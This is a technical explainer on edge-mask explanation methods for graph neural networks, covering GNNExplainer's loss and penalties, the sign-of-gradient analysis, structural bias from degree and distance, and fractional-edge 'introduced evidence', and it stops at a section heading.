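# Edge-mask explanations of graph neural networks: edge importance or structural bias

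## How graph neural networks use edges and what an edge mask is meant to measure

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In chemistry, the nodes are usually atoms and the edges are bonds. Other graphs link people by friendship or papers by citation. The network keeps a vector of numbers for every node, updates it several times by combining messages from the node's neighbours, and computes its prediction from the final vectors. A prediction about one node therefore depends on many others, and the output doesn't show which edges mattered.

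Edge masks are a common way to find out which edges matter to a prediction. An edge mask is a set of weights between 0 and 1, one per edge, that scale the messages passing along the edges. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until a few heavily weighted edges are enough to reproduce the prediction, and the user reads the final weights as importance scores. But the weights also depend on an edge's position: how many other edges its end nodes have, which labels surround it, and how far it lies from the target node, whose prediction is being explained. *Network Design through Graph Neural Networks* (Loveland and Caceres, 2023) found that edges can receive high gradients for such structural reasons rather than for their importance, and called this a bias. Whether it is a bias depends on the standard used to judge importance, and people who work with edge masks have used at least three.

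### Graphs, degree and homophily

Cora, a standard test graph for GNNs, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has one of seven class labels and a feature vector that records which words the paper contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a network on the labels of 20 papers per class and tested it on 1,000 others.

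The degree of a node is the number of edges it has. The average in Cora is about four, though degrees in citation networks vary widely. A node's homophily is the share of its neighbours that have the same label as it does, so a paper with four links, three of them to papers of its own class, has a homophily of 0.75. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other as a key principle of many real networks. Many GNNs depend on this tendency, because combining a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors helps when the neighbours are similar. The same paper found that GNNs built on this assumption generalise poorly to graphs where linked nodes mostly differ.

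Most graphs in this literature are undirected, but each message goes from one node to another, so software stores an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction. An explainer can give the two arcs different weights, and researchers then have to decide whether to rank the arcs separately or add their weights.

### Message passing in three common networks

Each layer of a GNN does the same three things. It computes a message along every arc, adds up (or otherwise aggregates) the messages arriving at each node, and combines the total with the node's old vector to make a new one. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write this in a form that makes the differences between networks easy to see. With a sum as the aggregator it reads

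$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{(u,v)\in E}c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)},h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers, starting from its features; $\psi$ computes the message from $u$ to $v$; $\phi$ updates the vector of $v$; and $c_{uv}$ is a coefficient on the arc from $u$ to $v$. The question of edge importance mostly concerns $c_{uv}$.

In the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced, the coefficient is simply 1:

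$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(l)}+\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u^{(l)}\Big),$$

where MLP is a small ordinary neural network, $\epsilon$ a fixed or learned number and $\mathcal N(v)$ the set of neighbours. A plain sum preserves counts. If every neighbour is red, an average comes out the same for two neighbours as for ten, while the sum is five times larger in the second case. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about averages and notes that more elaborate designs have not displaced the plain sum in routine use.

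The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling divides each message by a function of degree before adding:

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}}\,W h_u^{(l)}\Big).$$

$W$ is a matrix of learned weights, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $\tilde d$ is the degree plus one, because the network adds a loop from each node to itself. This degree normalisation handles nodes of very different degree and keeps the values stable over many layers, but it also makes the strength of every arc depend on degree. If a target node has three edges, a neighbour with no other edge sends its message with coefficient $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 4}\approx 0.35$. A hub with 99 edges sends its message with coefficient $1/\sqrt{100\cdot 4}=0.05$, about one seventh as much, whatever the message contains.

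Graph attention networks (GATs) learn the coefficient. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, have a small network compute a score $e_{uv}$ from the vectors of both end nodes and then turn the scores at each receiving node into shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{\exp(e_{uv})}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal N(v)}\exp(e_{kv})},\qquad h_v^{(l+1)}=\rho\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\alpha_{uv}\,W h_u^{(l)}\Big),$$

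with $\rho$ a nonlinear function and the node itself counted among its neighbours. The shares compete, so a node with many neighbours has less to give each of them on average. It is tempting to stop here and read $\alpha_{uv}$ as the importance of the edge. The objection of Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, is that an arc has the same attention value whichever node's prediction is in question, although an edge can be essential for one node and irrelevant to another.

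In all three networks, each layer moves information one hop, so a network with $L$ layers bases its prediction for a node on the features of nodes at most $L$ hops away. In a two-layer network, for example, a node $k$ two hops from the target $i$ can send its vector to the node $j$ between them in the first layer, and $j$ can pass it on to $i$ in the second. Ying and colleagues call the part of the graph used in this calculation the target's computation graph. For the simplified two-layer network that Loveland and Caceres analyse, the derivative of the target's vector with respect to an edge outside this range is exactly zero.

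GCNs are a small exception to this boundary. An edge from a node exactly $L$ hops away to one further out carries no message that reaches the target within $L$ layers. But it still counts towards the degree of the nearer node, so deleting it changes a coefficient used in the prediction.

### GNNExplainer step by step

GNNExplainer, published in 2019, is the method from which most later edge masks descend. It takes a trained network $\Phi$, whose own weights stay fixed, and a target node $v$ with its prediction $\hat y$. It can also mask node features, which matter less here. The stated goal is a small subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

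$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Since the network is fixed, $H(Y)$ is constant, so the task is to find the subgraph that makes the prediction least uncertain when the network receives only that subgraph. A size limit prevents the answer from being the whole computation graph.

Trying every subgraph is infeasible, because a computation graph with only 30 edges has more than a billion of them. Ying and colleagues therefore assume that each edge is included independently with its own probability, and feed the network the average graph, in which each edge's weight is its probability. Replacing the average over many graphs with one average graph relies on a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy, as they acknowledge. They report that in practice, with suitable penalties, the procedure tended to reach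 good explanations.

A second replacement changes the objective itself. Low entropy only means that the network is sure of something. To ask why it predicted a particular class, GNNExplainer minimises the cross-entropy between that class and the output on the masked graph, which for a single class is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each edge gets an unrestricted number $m_{ij}$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes this into a weight $\omega_{ij}=\sigma(m_{ij})$ between 0 and 1. With the two penalties that He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, list as the most popular in current implementations, the loss is

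$$\mathcal L=-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y\mid A_c\odot\Omega,\,X_c\big)+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)}\omega_{ij}+\beta H(\Omega),$$

$$H(\Omega)=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)}\Big(\omega_{ij}\log\omega_{ij}+(1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\Big).$$

$A_c$ is the table of which nodes the computation graph connects, $X_c$ holds the node features, $\Omega$ is the table of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The size penalty adds $\alpha$ to the loss for every unit of weight. Ying and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so, leaving the entropy term aside, raising one edge's weight from 0 to 1 lowers the loss only if it multiplies the probability of the predicted class by more than about 1.005. The entropy penalty, with strength $\beta$, is highest at a weight of one half, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

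The program then runs a loop:

1. Give every $m_{ij}$ a random starting value.
2. Run the frozen network on the masked graph and compute the loss.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each weight, and multiply by $\omega_{ij}(1-\omega_{ij})$, the slope of the sigmoid, to get the gradient for $m_{ij}$.
4. Move every $m_{ij}$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 2. The original paper repeats this 100 to 300 times.
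5. Rank the edges by their final weights, drop those below a threshold and, for a node's prediction, keep the connected piece that contains the target.

Only the prediction term adjusts an edge's mask weight according to what the edge does in the network. The size penalty treats all edges alike, and the entropy penalty depends only on the weight's current value. This is the background to He and colleagues' finding that, under certain conditions, the finished mask follows the sign of the edge gradient.

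Some practical choices affect the result more than the formulas suggest. Di Mauro and colleagues found that GNNExplainer often gives conflicting explanations of the same graph when run from different random starts. The threshold, which sets the size of the explanation, also matters. In the benchmarks where GNNExplainer beat gradient and attention baselines, Ying and colleagues matched this size to that of the known answer, which a user with a real graph does not have; for real graphs they set it to ten. Implementations can also differ from the formula, which applies the mask to the connection table. PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library, instead multiplies each message by its weight after degree normalisation. This makes no difference in a GIN, but in a GCN it determines whether lowering one edge's weight strengthens the others.

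### Masks from a shared network and masks for each layer

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed a year later, trains one small network to produce masks for all of them. For a target $v$ it scores the edge between $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}_\Psi(z_i\,\|\,z_j\,\|\,z_v),$$

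where the $z$ are the final node vectors of the GNN under explanation and $\|$ joins them end to end. During training it turns the score into a random weight close to 0 or 1, with higher scores making 1 more likely, and adjusts the shared parameters $\Psi$ so that the masked graphs reproduce the GNN's predictions across many instances. Explaining a new node then takes no further descent. The price is that two edges whose end nodes have the same vectors must get the same score for a given target, even if they do different work in the graph.

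GraphMask gives every edge a separate gate in every layer. This makes sense because the network uses the same edge more than once, and an edge can matter in the first layer and be idle in the second. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, also avoid setting a dropped message to zero. They replace it with a learned baseline vector $b^{(k)}$:

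$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)}=z_{uv}^{(k)}\,m_{uv}^{(k)}+\big(1-z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\,b^{(k)}.$$

Removing an edge outright can make it look important because of structural bias. A GNN trained on high-degree nodes may become unstable when a node suddenly has few neighbours, so removing an edge could change the prediction even if the edge's only role is to keep the degree up.

A shared network computes the gate $z$ from only the two node vectors and the message, without access to the final prediction. This restriction is meant to rule out what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. They illustrate the bias with a star-shaped graph and a model that predicts whether the centre has more black edges than blue ones. GNNExplainer keeps a single black edge, which is enough to get the right answer because one is more than zero, but the model had compared all the black edges with all the blue ones.

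### Edge gradient and occlusion

There are two simpler ways to score an edge, and they serve as reference points for masks. Write $\Phi(v;G)$ for the network's output at the target $v$ on the graph $G$. The edge gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the edge's weight changes:

$$\mathrm{Grad}_v(i,j)=\frac{\partial\,\Phi(v;G)}{\partial\omega_{ij}},$$

normally taken with all weights at 1, the unmasked graph. Occlusion removes the edge alone and records the difference:

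$$\mathrm{Occ}_v(i,j)=\Phi(v;G)-\Phi\big(v;G\setminus(i,j)\big).$$

The edge gradient and occlusion agree in a one-layer linear network with a plain sum, but they can differ greatly in other networks. Suppose the output is a probability, the sigmoid of a raw score, and a single edge contributes 8 to the raw score while everything else contributes 0. The probability is 0.9997, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the edge gradient is about 0.003, yet removing the edge lowers the probability to 0.5. Measured on the raw score, both methods give 8. Occlusion can also miss important edges because it removes only one at a time. If either of two edges is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

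Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two ways of removing an edge. Deleting it from the graph makes the network recompute degrees and attention coefficients, whereas silencing it removes only its message and leaves all other coefficients unchanged. They prove that the two give identical outputs in GINs that sum their messages. The two can differ in a network that averages. Suppose a node receives the messages 6, 3 and 3, so its output is 4. Silencing one of the 3s gives $(6+0+3)/3=3$, so the edge scores $+1$. Deleting it gives $(6+3)/2=4.5$, so the same edge scores $-0.5$. The gradient with respect to the edge's mask weight also changes sign. It is $+1$ if the weight acts on the message after averaging, and $-1/3$ if the weight also enters the count of neighbours. A mask trained with the first gradient keeps the edge, and one trained with the second tends to discard it. Both results are valid,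 because the edge carries evidence for the output but also dilutes stronger evidence from elsewhere. The occlusion formula of He and colleagues, given above, deletes the edge and so includes the dilution.

### Three standards of importance

The most literal standard for an edge's importance is its effect on the output of the model being explained. Luo and colleagues call an edge important if removing it changes the prediction dramatically, and irrelevant otherwise. When researchers score a whole explanation this way, they call the score fidelity. Deletion fidelity measures how much the output changes when the top-scored edges are removed, while sufficiency measures whether those edges alone preserve the prediction. Neither requires knowing the right answer in advance. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation, so sufficiency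 needs a limit on the explanation's size.

Under the ground-truth standard, an edge is important if the dataset's maker designated it as a reason for the label. Dataset makers usually create such edges by adding known structures to a graph. For the benchmark BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues generated a random graph of 300 nodes, attached 80 small "houses" of five nodes each, and labelled every node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses. The edges of a house are the ground-truth explanation for its nodes. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparative study, calls agreement with the ground truth "plausibility" and distinguishes it from fidelity to the model, which may not use the designated edges. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that on this benchmark a square or a triangle is usually also enough for the correct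 prediction, so some of the designated edges are unnecessary.

Loveland and Caceres apply a third standard, usefulness for a task outside the GNN. They want to change a network, for example by lengthening the shortest path between two nodes or reducing the number of triangles, and they use edge scores from a GNN to choose which edges to delete. Ordinary graph software then measures the result. If the GNN has learned the task imperfectly, even a mask that describes it with complete accuracy will pick some wrong edges.

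*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), drawing on work by Faber and colleagues, describes a case where the standards for judging an edge mask conflict. In its dataset, graphs of class 0 contain a planted pattern A and graphs of class 1 contain a pattern B. A GNN can solve this by predicting class 0 by default and switching to class 1 when it detects B. An edge inside pattern A belongs to the ground-truth explanation for class 0, but removing it does not change the model's output, because the model does not use A. A mask that gives this edge a weight near zero is therefore wrong by the ground-truth standard, even though it describes the model correctly. If A were a toxic group that a chemist wanted to break up, the edge would also be important for the chemist's task, and a mask from this model would not help to find it.

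The standards do not always conflict. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explanation methods on three datasets with known correct explanations. It found a strong positive correlation between scores against the ground truth and scores based on whether the chosen edges are necessary and sufficient for the prediction. This is some reassurance for anyone choosing between methods, but weaker evidence about individual edges, because both measures can rank the methods in the same order even when every method picks some wrong edges.

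Structural bias is a tendency to score edges by their position in the graph more than the chosen standard warrants. A mask that systematically gives higher weights to edges near the target is faithful to the model if the model's output responds more to those edges. But Loveland and Caceres consider a user who wants to remove false edges from a graph where they are spread evenly. Distance from the target doesn't help this user identify false edges, so weighting nearby edges more heavily leads to wrong deletions.

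## Theory: a learned mask follows the sign of the edge gradient

He and colleagues worked out what determines an edge's final weight in GNNExplainer under simplifying conditions, which helps in judging whether edge masks favour certain positions in a graph. Training drives the weight towards 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the score of the predicted class, and towards 0 if it always lowers that score. The size of the effect mostly does not affect the final weight, although the penalty on mask size restores some of its influence.

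### One linear layer

The simplest case is a GNN with a single layer that adds up its messages, with no nonlinear function and no constant term. It sorts nodes into two classes, + and −, and the probability of + is the sigmoid of a raw score $z_v$. Suppose the prediction for the target $v$ is +, and let $c_u=Wx_u$ be the number that neighbour $u$ adds to the raw score. With a mask weight on each edge, and leaving the penalties out for now,

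$$z_v=\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}\omega_{uv}\,c_u,\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma(z_v),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\omega_{uv}}=-\big(1-\sigma(z_v)\big)\,c_u.$$

The factor $1-\sigma(z_v)$, the probability of the other class, is always positive and the same for every edge. Whether a weight rises or falls therefore depends only on the sign of $c_u$, which here is also the edge gradient. Descent raises every weight with a positive $c_u$ until it reaches 1 and lowers every weight with a negative $c_u$ until it reaches 0. This is the first proposition of He and colleagues, that the best explanation keeps exactly the edges with a positive contribution.

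Suppose four edges contribute 3, 0.2, 0 and −1. The raw score on the full graph is 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90. The best mask keeps the first two edges and drops the last, which raises the probability to 0.96. The third edge can have any weight without changing the result. Occlusion and the edge gradient would both score the edges 3, 0.2, 0 and −1. The best mask can be worked out from the signs of these scores alone, so the scores can't be recovered from it.

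GNNExplainer's original objective, maximising mutual information, gives the same mask here. The prediction is +, so the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones, and keeping all the positive ones also makes the output as certain as possible.

### Deeper networks

The second proposition covers one edge in a network of any depth, with all other weights held fixed. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\omega_{ij}}=-\big(1-\sigma(z_v)\big)\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial\omega_{ij}}.$$

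If $\partial z_v/\partial\omega_{ij}$ is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, the loss falls as the weight increases, so the best weight is 1; if it is negative throughout, the best weight is 0. This holds even for a nonlinear network, as long as the gradient keeps its sign, but it assumes that the loss is the cross-entropy with the predicted class. Under the literal mutual-information objective, an edge whose removal takes the raw score from 0.5 to −3 would be better left out, because the prediction has lower entropy without it, even though the predicted class changes.

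Even a linear network can break the condition on the sign. Take two linear layers that sum their messages, and one mask weight $\omega$ for both arcs of an undirected edge at the target. The target's own features can cross the edge in the first layer and return over it in the second, so their contribution scales with $\omega^2$. Messages from the neighbour's other neighbours cross it once and scale with $\omega$. If these contributions are 1 and −1.5, and the rest of the graph adds 2, then

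$$z_v=\omega^2-1.5\,\omega+2.$$

On the unmasked graph the gradient is $+0.5$, which suggests keeping the edge. At a weight of one half, about where GNNExplainer starts, the gradient is $-0.5$, so descent lowers the weight to 0. The mask is right here and the gradient on the unmasked graph is misleading, since removing the edge raises the score from 1.5 to 2.

Ying and colleagues had a related reason for rejecting plain gradients as explanations. The output can change steeply over a very small interval of an edge's weight and hardly at all elsewhere. A mask is less vulnerable to this because training computes the gradient at many values of the weight. But each gradient only moves the weight up or down, and the final value doesn't measure how much the edge contributed.

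### The size of the effect

The usual software makes this loss of information about size worse than the mathematics requires. By default, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* runs 100 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so on the first step every unrestricted number $m_{ij}$ moves up or down by 0.01, whatever the size of its gradient. If the gradient stays steady, $m_{ij}$ keeps moving by about 0.01 per step. After 100 steps it has moved by about 1, which takes the edge's weight from 0.5 to roughly 0.73 or 0.27. In the four-edge example, the edges contributing 3 and 0.2 finish with nearly the same weight.

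So with default settings a mask does not reach 0 or 1, and its random starting values can affect the final scores. PyTorch Geometric draws the starting values of $m_{ij}$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes. For a molecule of 20 atoms this is 0.32, about a third of the distance that Adam covers. Edges whose $m_{ij}$ moves at the same speed keep their starting order, so part of the ranking among the highest-scored edges is noise. This may be one reason Di Mauro and colleagues got conflicting explanations of the same graph from different random starts.

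Losing the gradient's size matters little if the goal is to find a set of edges that reproduces the prediction, but it matters a lot if the goal is to rank edges by their effect on the output. He and colleagues suggest that this loss may explain why plain edge gradients have outperformed GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

The mask also ends near 0 both for edges that count against the prediction and for edges that don't affect it. Faber and colleagues had observed this earlier, and the second proposition explains why it happens for negative edges. If importance means effect on the output, the mask is wrong about negative edges. In the example, removing the edge that contributes −1 changes the score, unlike removing the edge that contributes 0.

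With two classes, a simple remedy is to run GNNExplainer a second time with the other class as the target, so that it keeps the edges that count against the original prediction. In a synthetic one-layer test, He and colleagues subtracted the second mask from the first and got scores very close to the raw edge gradients.

### What the penalties add

The size penalty adds $\alpha$ to the derivative of the loss for every edge, at every weight. An edge's weight therefore rises only if the prediction term is stronger than this constant push towards 0. Writing $p$ for the current probability of the predicted class and leaving the entropy term aside, the condition is

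$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial\omega_{ij}}>\frac{\alpha}{1-p}.$$

At the usual $\alpha=0.005$, the threshold is 0.05 when $p$ is 0.9 and 5 when $p$ is 0.999. A positive gradient is no longer enough to keep an edge, and the edge has to contribute more when the network is more confident on the masked graph.

This is also why irrelevant edges end up with low weights, like edges with negative evidence. The prediction term doesn't push an edge that has no effect, so without the size penalty its weight would stay near one half, and a user could tell it apart from an edge that training had driven down. The penalty lowers its weight, and Adam does this about as fast as for an edge with strong negative evidence, because it rescales the small constant gradient like any other. PyTorch Geometric leaves edges whose first gradient is exactly zero out of the penalties and sets their final score to 0.

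The threshold lets structural differences affect the mask. In the GCN example from the previous section, the message from a neighbour with no other edge had coefficient 0.35, and the message from a hub had coefficient 0.05. Suppose both messages would add 0.5 to the raw score before degree normalisation. After normalisation, they add about 0.18 and 0.025. Both gradients are positive, so the sign rule keeps both edges. With the size penalty and $p=0.9$, the first edge gets a weight near 1 and the hub's edge gets a weight near 0, even though the difference in degree changed only the size of the gradient.

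The entropy penalty works differently. Its derivative is

$$\beta\,\frac{\partial H(\Omega)}{\partial\omega_{ij}}=-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\log\frac{\omega_{ij}}{1-\omega_{ij}}=-\frac{\beta\,m_{ij}}{|E|},$$

where the last step holds because $\omega_{ij}$ is the sigmoid of $m_{ij}$. The starting values of $m_{ij}$ average 0, so in expectation the entropy term has no effect at first. After the first step, $m_{ij}$ tends to be positive for edges that moved up and negative for edges that moved down, and the entropy term pushes each one further the same way. He and colleagues conclude that it merely speeds up the movement towards 0 or 1, provided that the sum of the prediction term's derivative and $\alpha$ keeps one sign over the whole range.

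How much the entropy term speeds things up depends on the number of edges, since the formula divides by $|E|$. With the default $\beta=1$ and $m_{ij}=1$, roughly the largest value a default run reaches, the entropy push is $1/|E|$. In a computation graph with more than 200 arcs, this is weaker than the size penalty's 0.005. In small graphs, the entropy push can matter from the start, because the masks start at one half only on average. For a molecule with 20 atoms and 40 arcs, a typical starting value of $|m_{ij}|=0.32$ produces an entropy push of 0.008 in a random direction, which is stronger than the size penalty.

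PyTorch Geometric also differs slightly from the analysis. It leaves both penalties out of the first step, which it uses to find which edges have a nonzero gradient. The mask value of an edge that helps only slightly therefore rises in that step, then usually starts to fall once the size penalty applies.

### The check on real data

To test whether the sign rule holds beyond these simple cases, He and colleagues turned it into an explainer called Positive Gradients. It gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient on the unmasked graph is positive and 0 otherwise, and trains no mask. They compared it with GNNExplainer on 120 networks, which were GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers and ReLU activations for each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets required node classification (the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and the website networks Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin), and three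 required graph classification (MUTAG, PROTEINS and Graph-SST2).

He and colleagues compared the masks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional and 0 when no edge has a positive score in both. GNNExplainer's masks resembled those of Positive Gradients, with a similarity of 0.957 for one Cora paper and a two-layer GCN. He and colleagues take this resemblance as a sign that GNNExplainer is insensitive to the size of the gradients.

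However, cosine similarity can be high even for a mask that ignores the gradients. A mask that gives every edge the same weight has a similarity of $\sqrt q$ with Positive Gradients, where $q$ is the share of edges with positive gradients. This is 0.71 when half the gradients are positive and 0.95 when nine in ten are. A high similarity is therefore strong evidence for the rule only where a substantial share of the gradients is negative. For reference, the comparison includes random masks and a mask that keeps every edge.

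Some of the 120 networks were also poor classifiers. A two-layer GIN classified only 24% of the Texas test nodes correctly, and the GATs with four and five layers did no better than chance on Graph-SST2. Poor accuracy is a limited problem here, because the proposition is about how the mask's training behaves and doesn't require the network to have learned anything useful.

He and colleagues tested the proposition's condition more directly by lowering the mask weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counting how many edge gradients changed sign. Only a small percentage did in node classification, with slightly more in deeper networks, but almost all did in graph classification. This may be partly because the graph classifiers used layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector.

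For node classification, the theorem and the observed similarity support each other. For graph classification, the condition fails almost everywhere, so the theorem cannot explain why the masks still resemble Positive Gradients. He and colleagues point out that in most networks, more gradients turned from positive to negative as the weight fell than from negative to positive. They suggest that the penalties may still lead GNNExplainer to keep edges whose gradient is positive at weight 1 and discard the rest. That is possible, but an edge whose gradient is positive near 1 and negative near 0 has a low point of the loss at both ends, so where its weight settles depends on where it started. The sign rule has therefore been observed for molecules and sentences but not yet proved.

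### Edges that depend on each other

Both propositions come from a simplified setting, mostly linear networks with two classes. As He and colleagues acknowledge, treating edges individually may also miss dependencies between them. All the weights change at once during training, so the sign rule can fail even in a network with one linear layer.

Suppose two edges each add 8 to the raw score and nothing else contributes. Both gradients are positive at every weight, so the sign rule keeps both edges. But one edge alone gives a probability of 0.9997, and adding the second barely raises it. With $\alpha=0.005$, the loss is about 0.010 when both edges have weight 1 and about 0.005 when one has weight 1 and the other 0. The best mask therefore drops one of two identical edges. The random start influences whether a run finds such a mask and which edge it drops.

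Schlichtkrull and colleagues criticised this behaviour in their star-shaped graph of black and blue edges. In a similar colour-counting test, He and colleagues found that GNNExplainer kept all the edges with positive gradients. They had lowered the size penalty to 0.001 and turned off the entropy penalty, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

The sign of an edge's gradient can also depend on another edge. If two edges contribute $\omega_1(2\omega_2-1)$ to the raw score, the first raises the score when the second is present and lowers it when the second is absent. Ying and colleagues give a realistic example, in which an edge matters only when another path closes a cycle with it. The proposition still holds for any fixed $\omega_2$, but it doesn't predict the final values of the two weights when they are learned together.

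The analysis does not cover methods such as PGExplainer, which compute edge weights with a shared network, because no weight can be updated independently along its own gradient.

### Fractional edges as introduced evidence

The argument so far depends on the gradient, which may be unreliable. Mask training computes it on graphs whose edges have weights such as 0.4 or 0.7, but most GNNs were trained only on edges that are present or absent. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues, calls the resulting problem "introduced evidence": any weight other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that was not in the original graph.

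In a GIN, four identical neighbours at weight 0.5 produce the same sum as two at weight 1. A network that recognises a chemical group or a house shape by counting neighbours then receives evidence for a node of degree two that the graph does not contain. The effect also grows with distance. In a linear network, a message that crosses three edges at weight 0.5 arrives at one eighth of its normal strength. GNNExplainer begins with all its weights near 0.5, so distant nodes contribute unusually little during its first steps, which often determine whether an edge's weight rises or falls.

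Yuan and colleagues conclude that GNNExplainer cannot avoid introduced evidence, because its final masks are still fractional even with the entropy penalty. A default run in PyTorch Geometric does produce fractional masks, with values from 0.27 to 0.73.

In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a GCN on BA-2motifs, a dataset of random graphs with either a house or a cycle attached, to classify which shape each graph contains. They then varied the edge weights of the attached shape and of the random part separately. Accuracy stayed high only when both weights were near 1. In one example, the GCN classified the original graph correctly but misclassified it when the shape's edges had weight 0.9 and all the others 0.3. A good mask for this graph would have roughly those weights, so here the loss would penalise the mask for approaching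 them.

Their remedy is to train a surrogate GNN and explain that instead of the original. They first train an explainer on the original GNN, then assign random weights to the edges, around a higher value for the top-scored edges and a lower value for the rest. They train the surrogate on both the original and the reweighted graphs, and rerun the explainer on it. Up to three rounds are enough. The table shows how well the scores matched the ground-truth explanation for GCNs, measured by AUC-ROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen ground-truth edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge, so 0.5 is chance. Each entry is an average over ten runs by Chen and colleagues.

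| Dataset | GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer on surrogate | PGExplainer | PGExplainer on surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.515 | 0.528 | 0.672 | 0.758 |
| MUTAG | 0.707 | 0.720 | 0.533 | 0.774 |
| Benzene | 0.604 | 0.595 | 0.541 | 0.662 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.650 | 0.686 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.784 | 0.802 |

PGExplainer gains about 0.10 on average and GNNExplainer about 0.01. If fractional weights were the main source of error, GNNExplainer should have gained more, because its weights are more fractional. On BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer remains close to chance even with a network that has learned to handle fractional edges. PGExplainer's results varied widely between runs, so part of its gain may come from steadier training.

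The new masks may also not describe the original model. Chen and colleagues prove that the original and the surrogate share the same explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each graph has a single explanation that stays the same when irrelevant edges are added. Their results on MUTAG make it doubtful that this always applies. The original GCN stayed accurate there when the ground-truth edges had low weights and the rest of the molecule had high ones, which suggests that it relied on the background. The surrogate had learned to focus on the ground-truth edges, so its masks may match the ground truth better but describe the original GCN less accurately.

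Other methods avoid fractional weights or reduce them. PGExplainer computes its random training weights as

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+s_{ij}}{\tau}\right),$$

with $\epsilon$ uniform between 0 and 1, $s_{ij}$ the edge's score and $\tau$ a "temperature" that, as Luo and colleagues explain, controls how closely the weights approximate a choice between 0 and 1. For an edge with a score of 0, about 80% of the drawn weights lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 1, but only 11% at a temperature of 0.1. Yuan and colleagues judge that this largely alleviates introduced evidence. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) goes further and rounds every weight to 0 or 1 before running the network, then computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. The network never sees a fractional edge, but the gradient that trains the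 mask is now an approximation. Search methods do without gradients and try whole subgraphs instead, which is slower or, when they add one element at a time, can get stuck on a poor choice.

Rounding removes the fractional weights, but the model still receives graphs unlike those it was trained on. When Chen and colleagues kept the ground-truth edges at full weight and reduced all the others towards 0, the accuracy of the original GCNs also fell sharply, because they had never been trained on a house motif or a chemical group on its own.

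## Theory: how degree, neighbours' labels and distance enter the gradient

When GNNExplainer uses a size penalty, an edge keeps a high weight only if its gradient exceeds a threshold. Anything that makes gradients larger in one part of a graph than in another can therefore change the mask. Loveland and Caceres derived three such influences in a simple two-layer GNN. Edges tend to get larger gradients if they are close to the target, if they lead to a neighbour with high degree, and if that neighbour has high homophily. Parts of the derivation need correcting. In a linear network, what remains after correction mostly describes how much each edge adds to the output, so it is a bias only if importance is defined differently.

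### A network whose features are noisy labels

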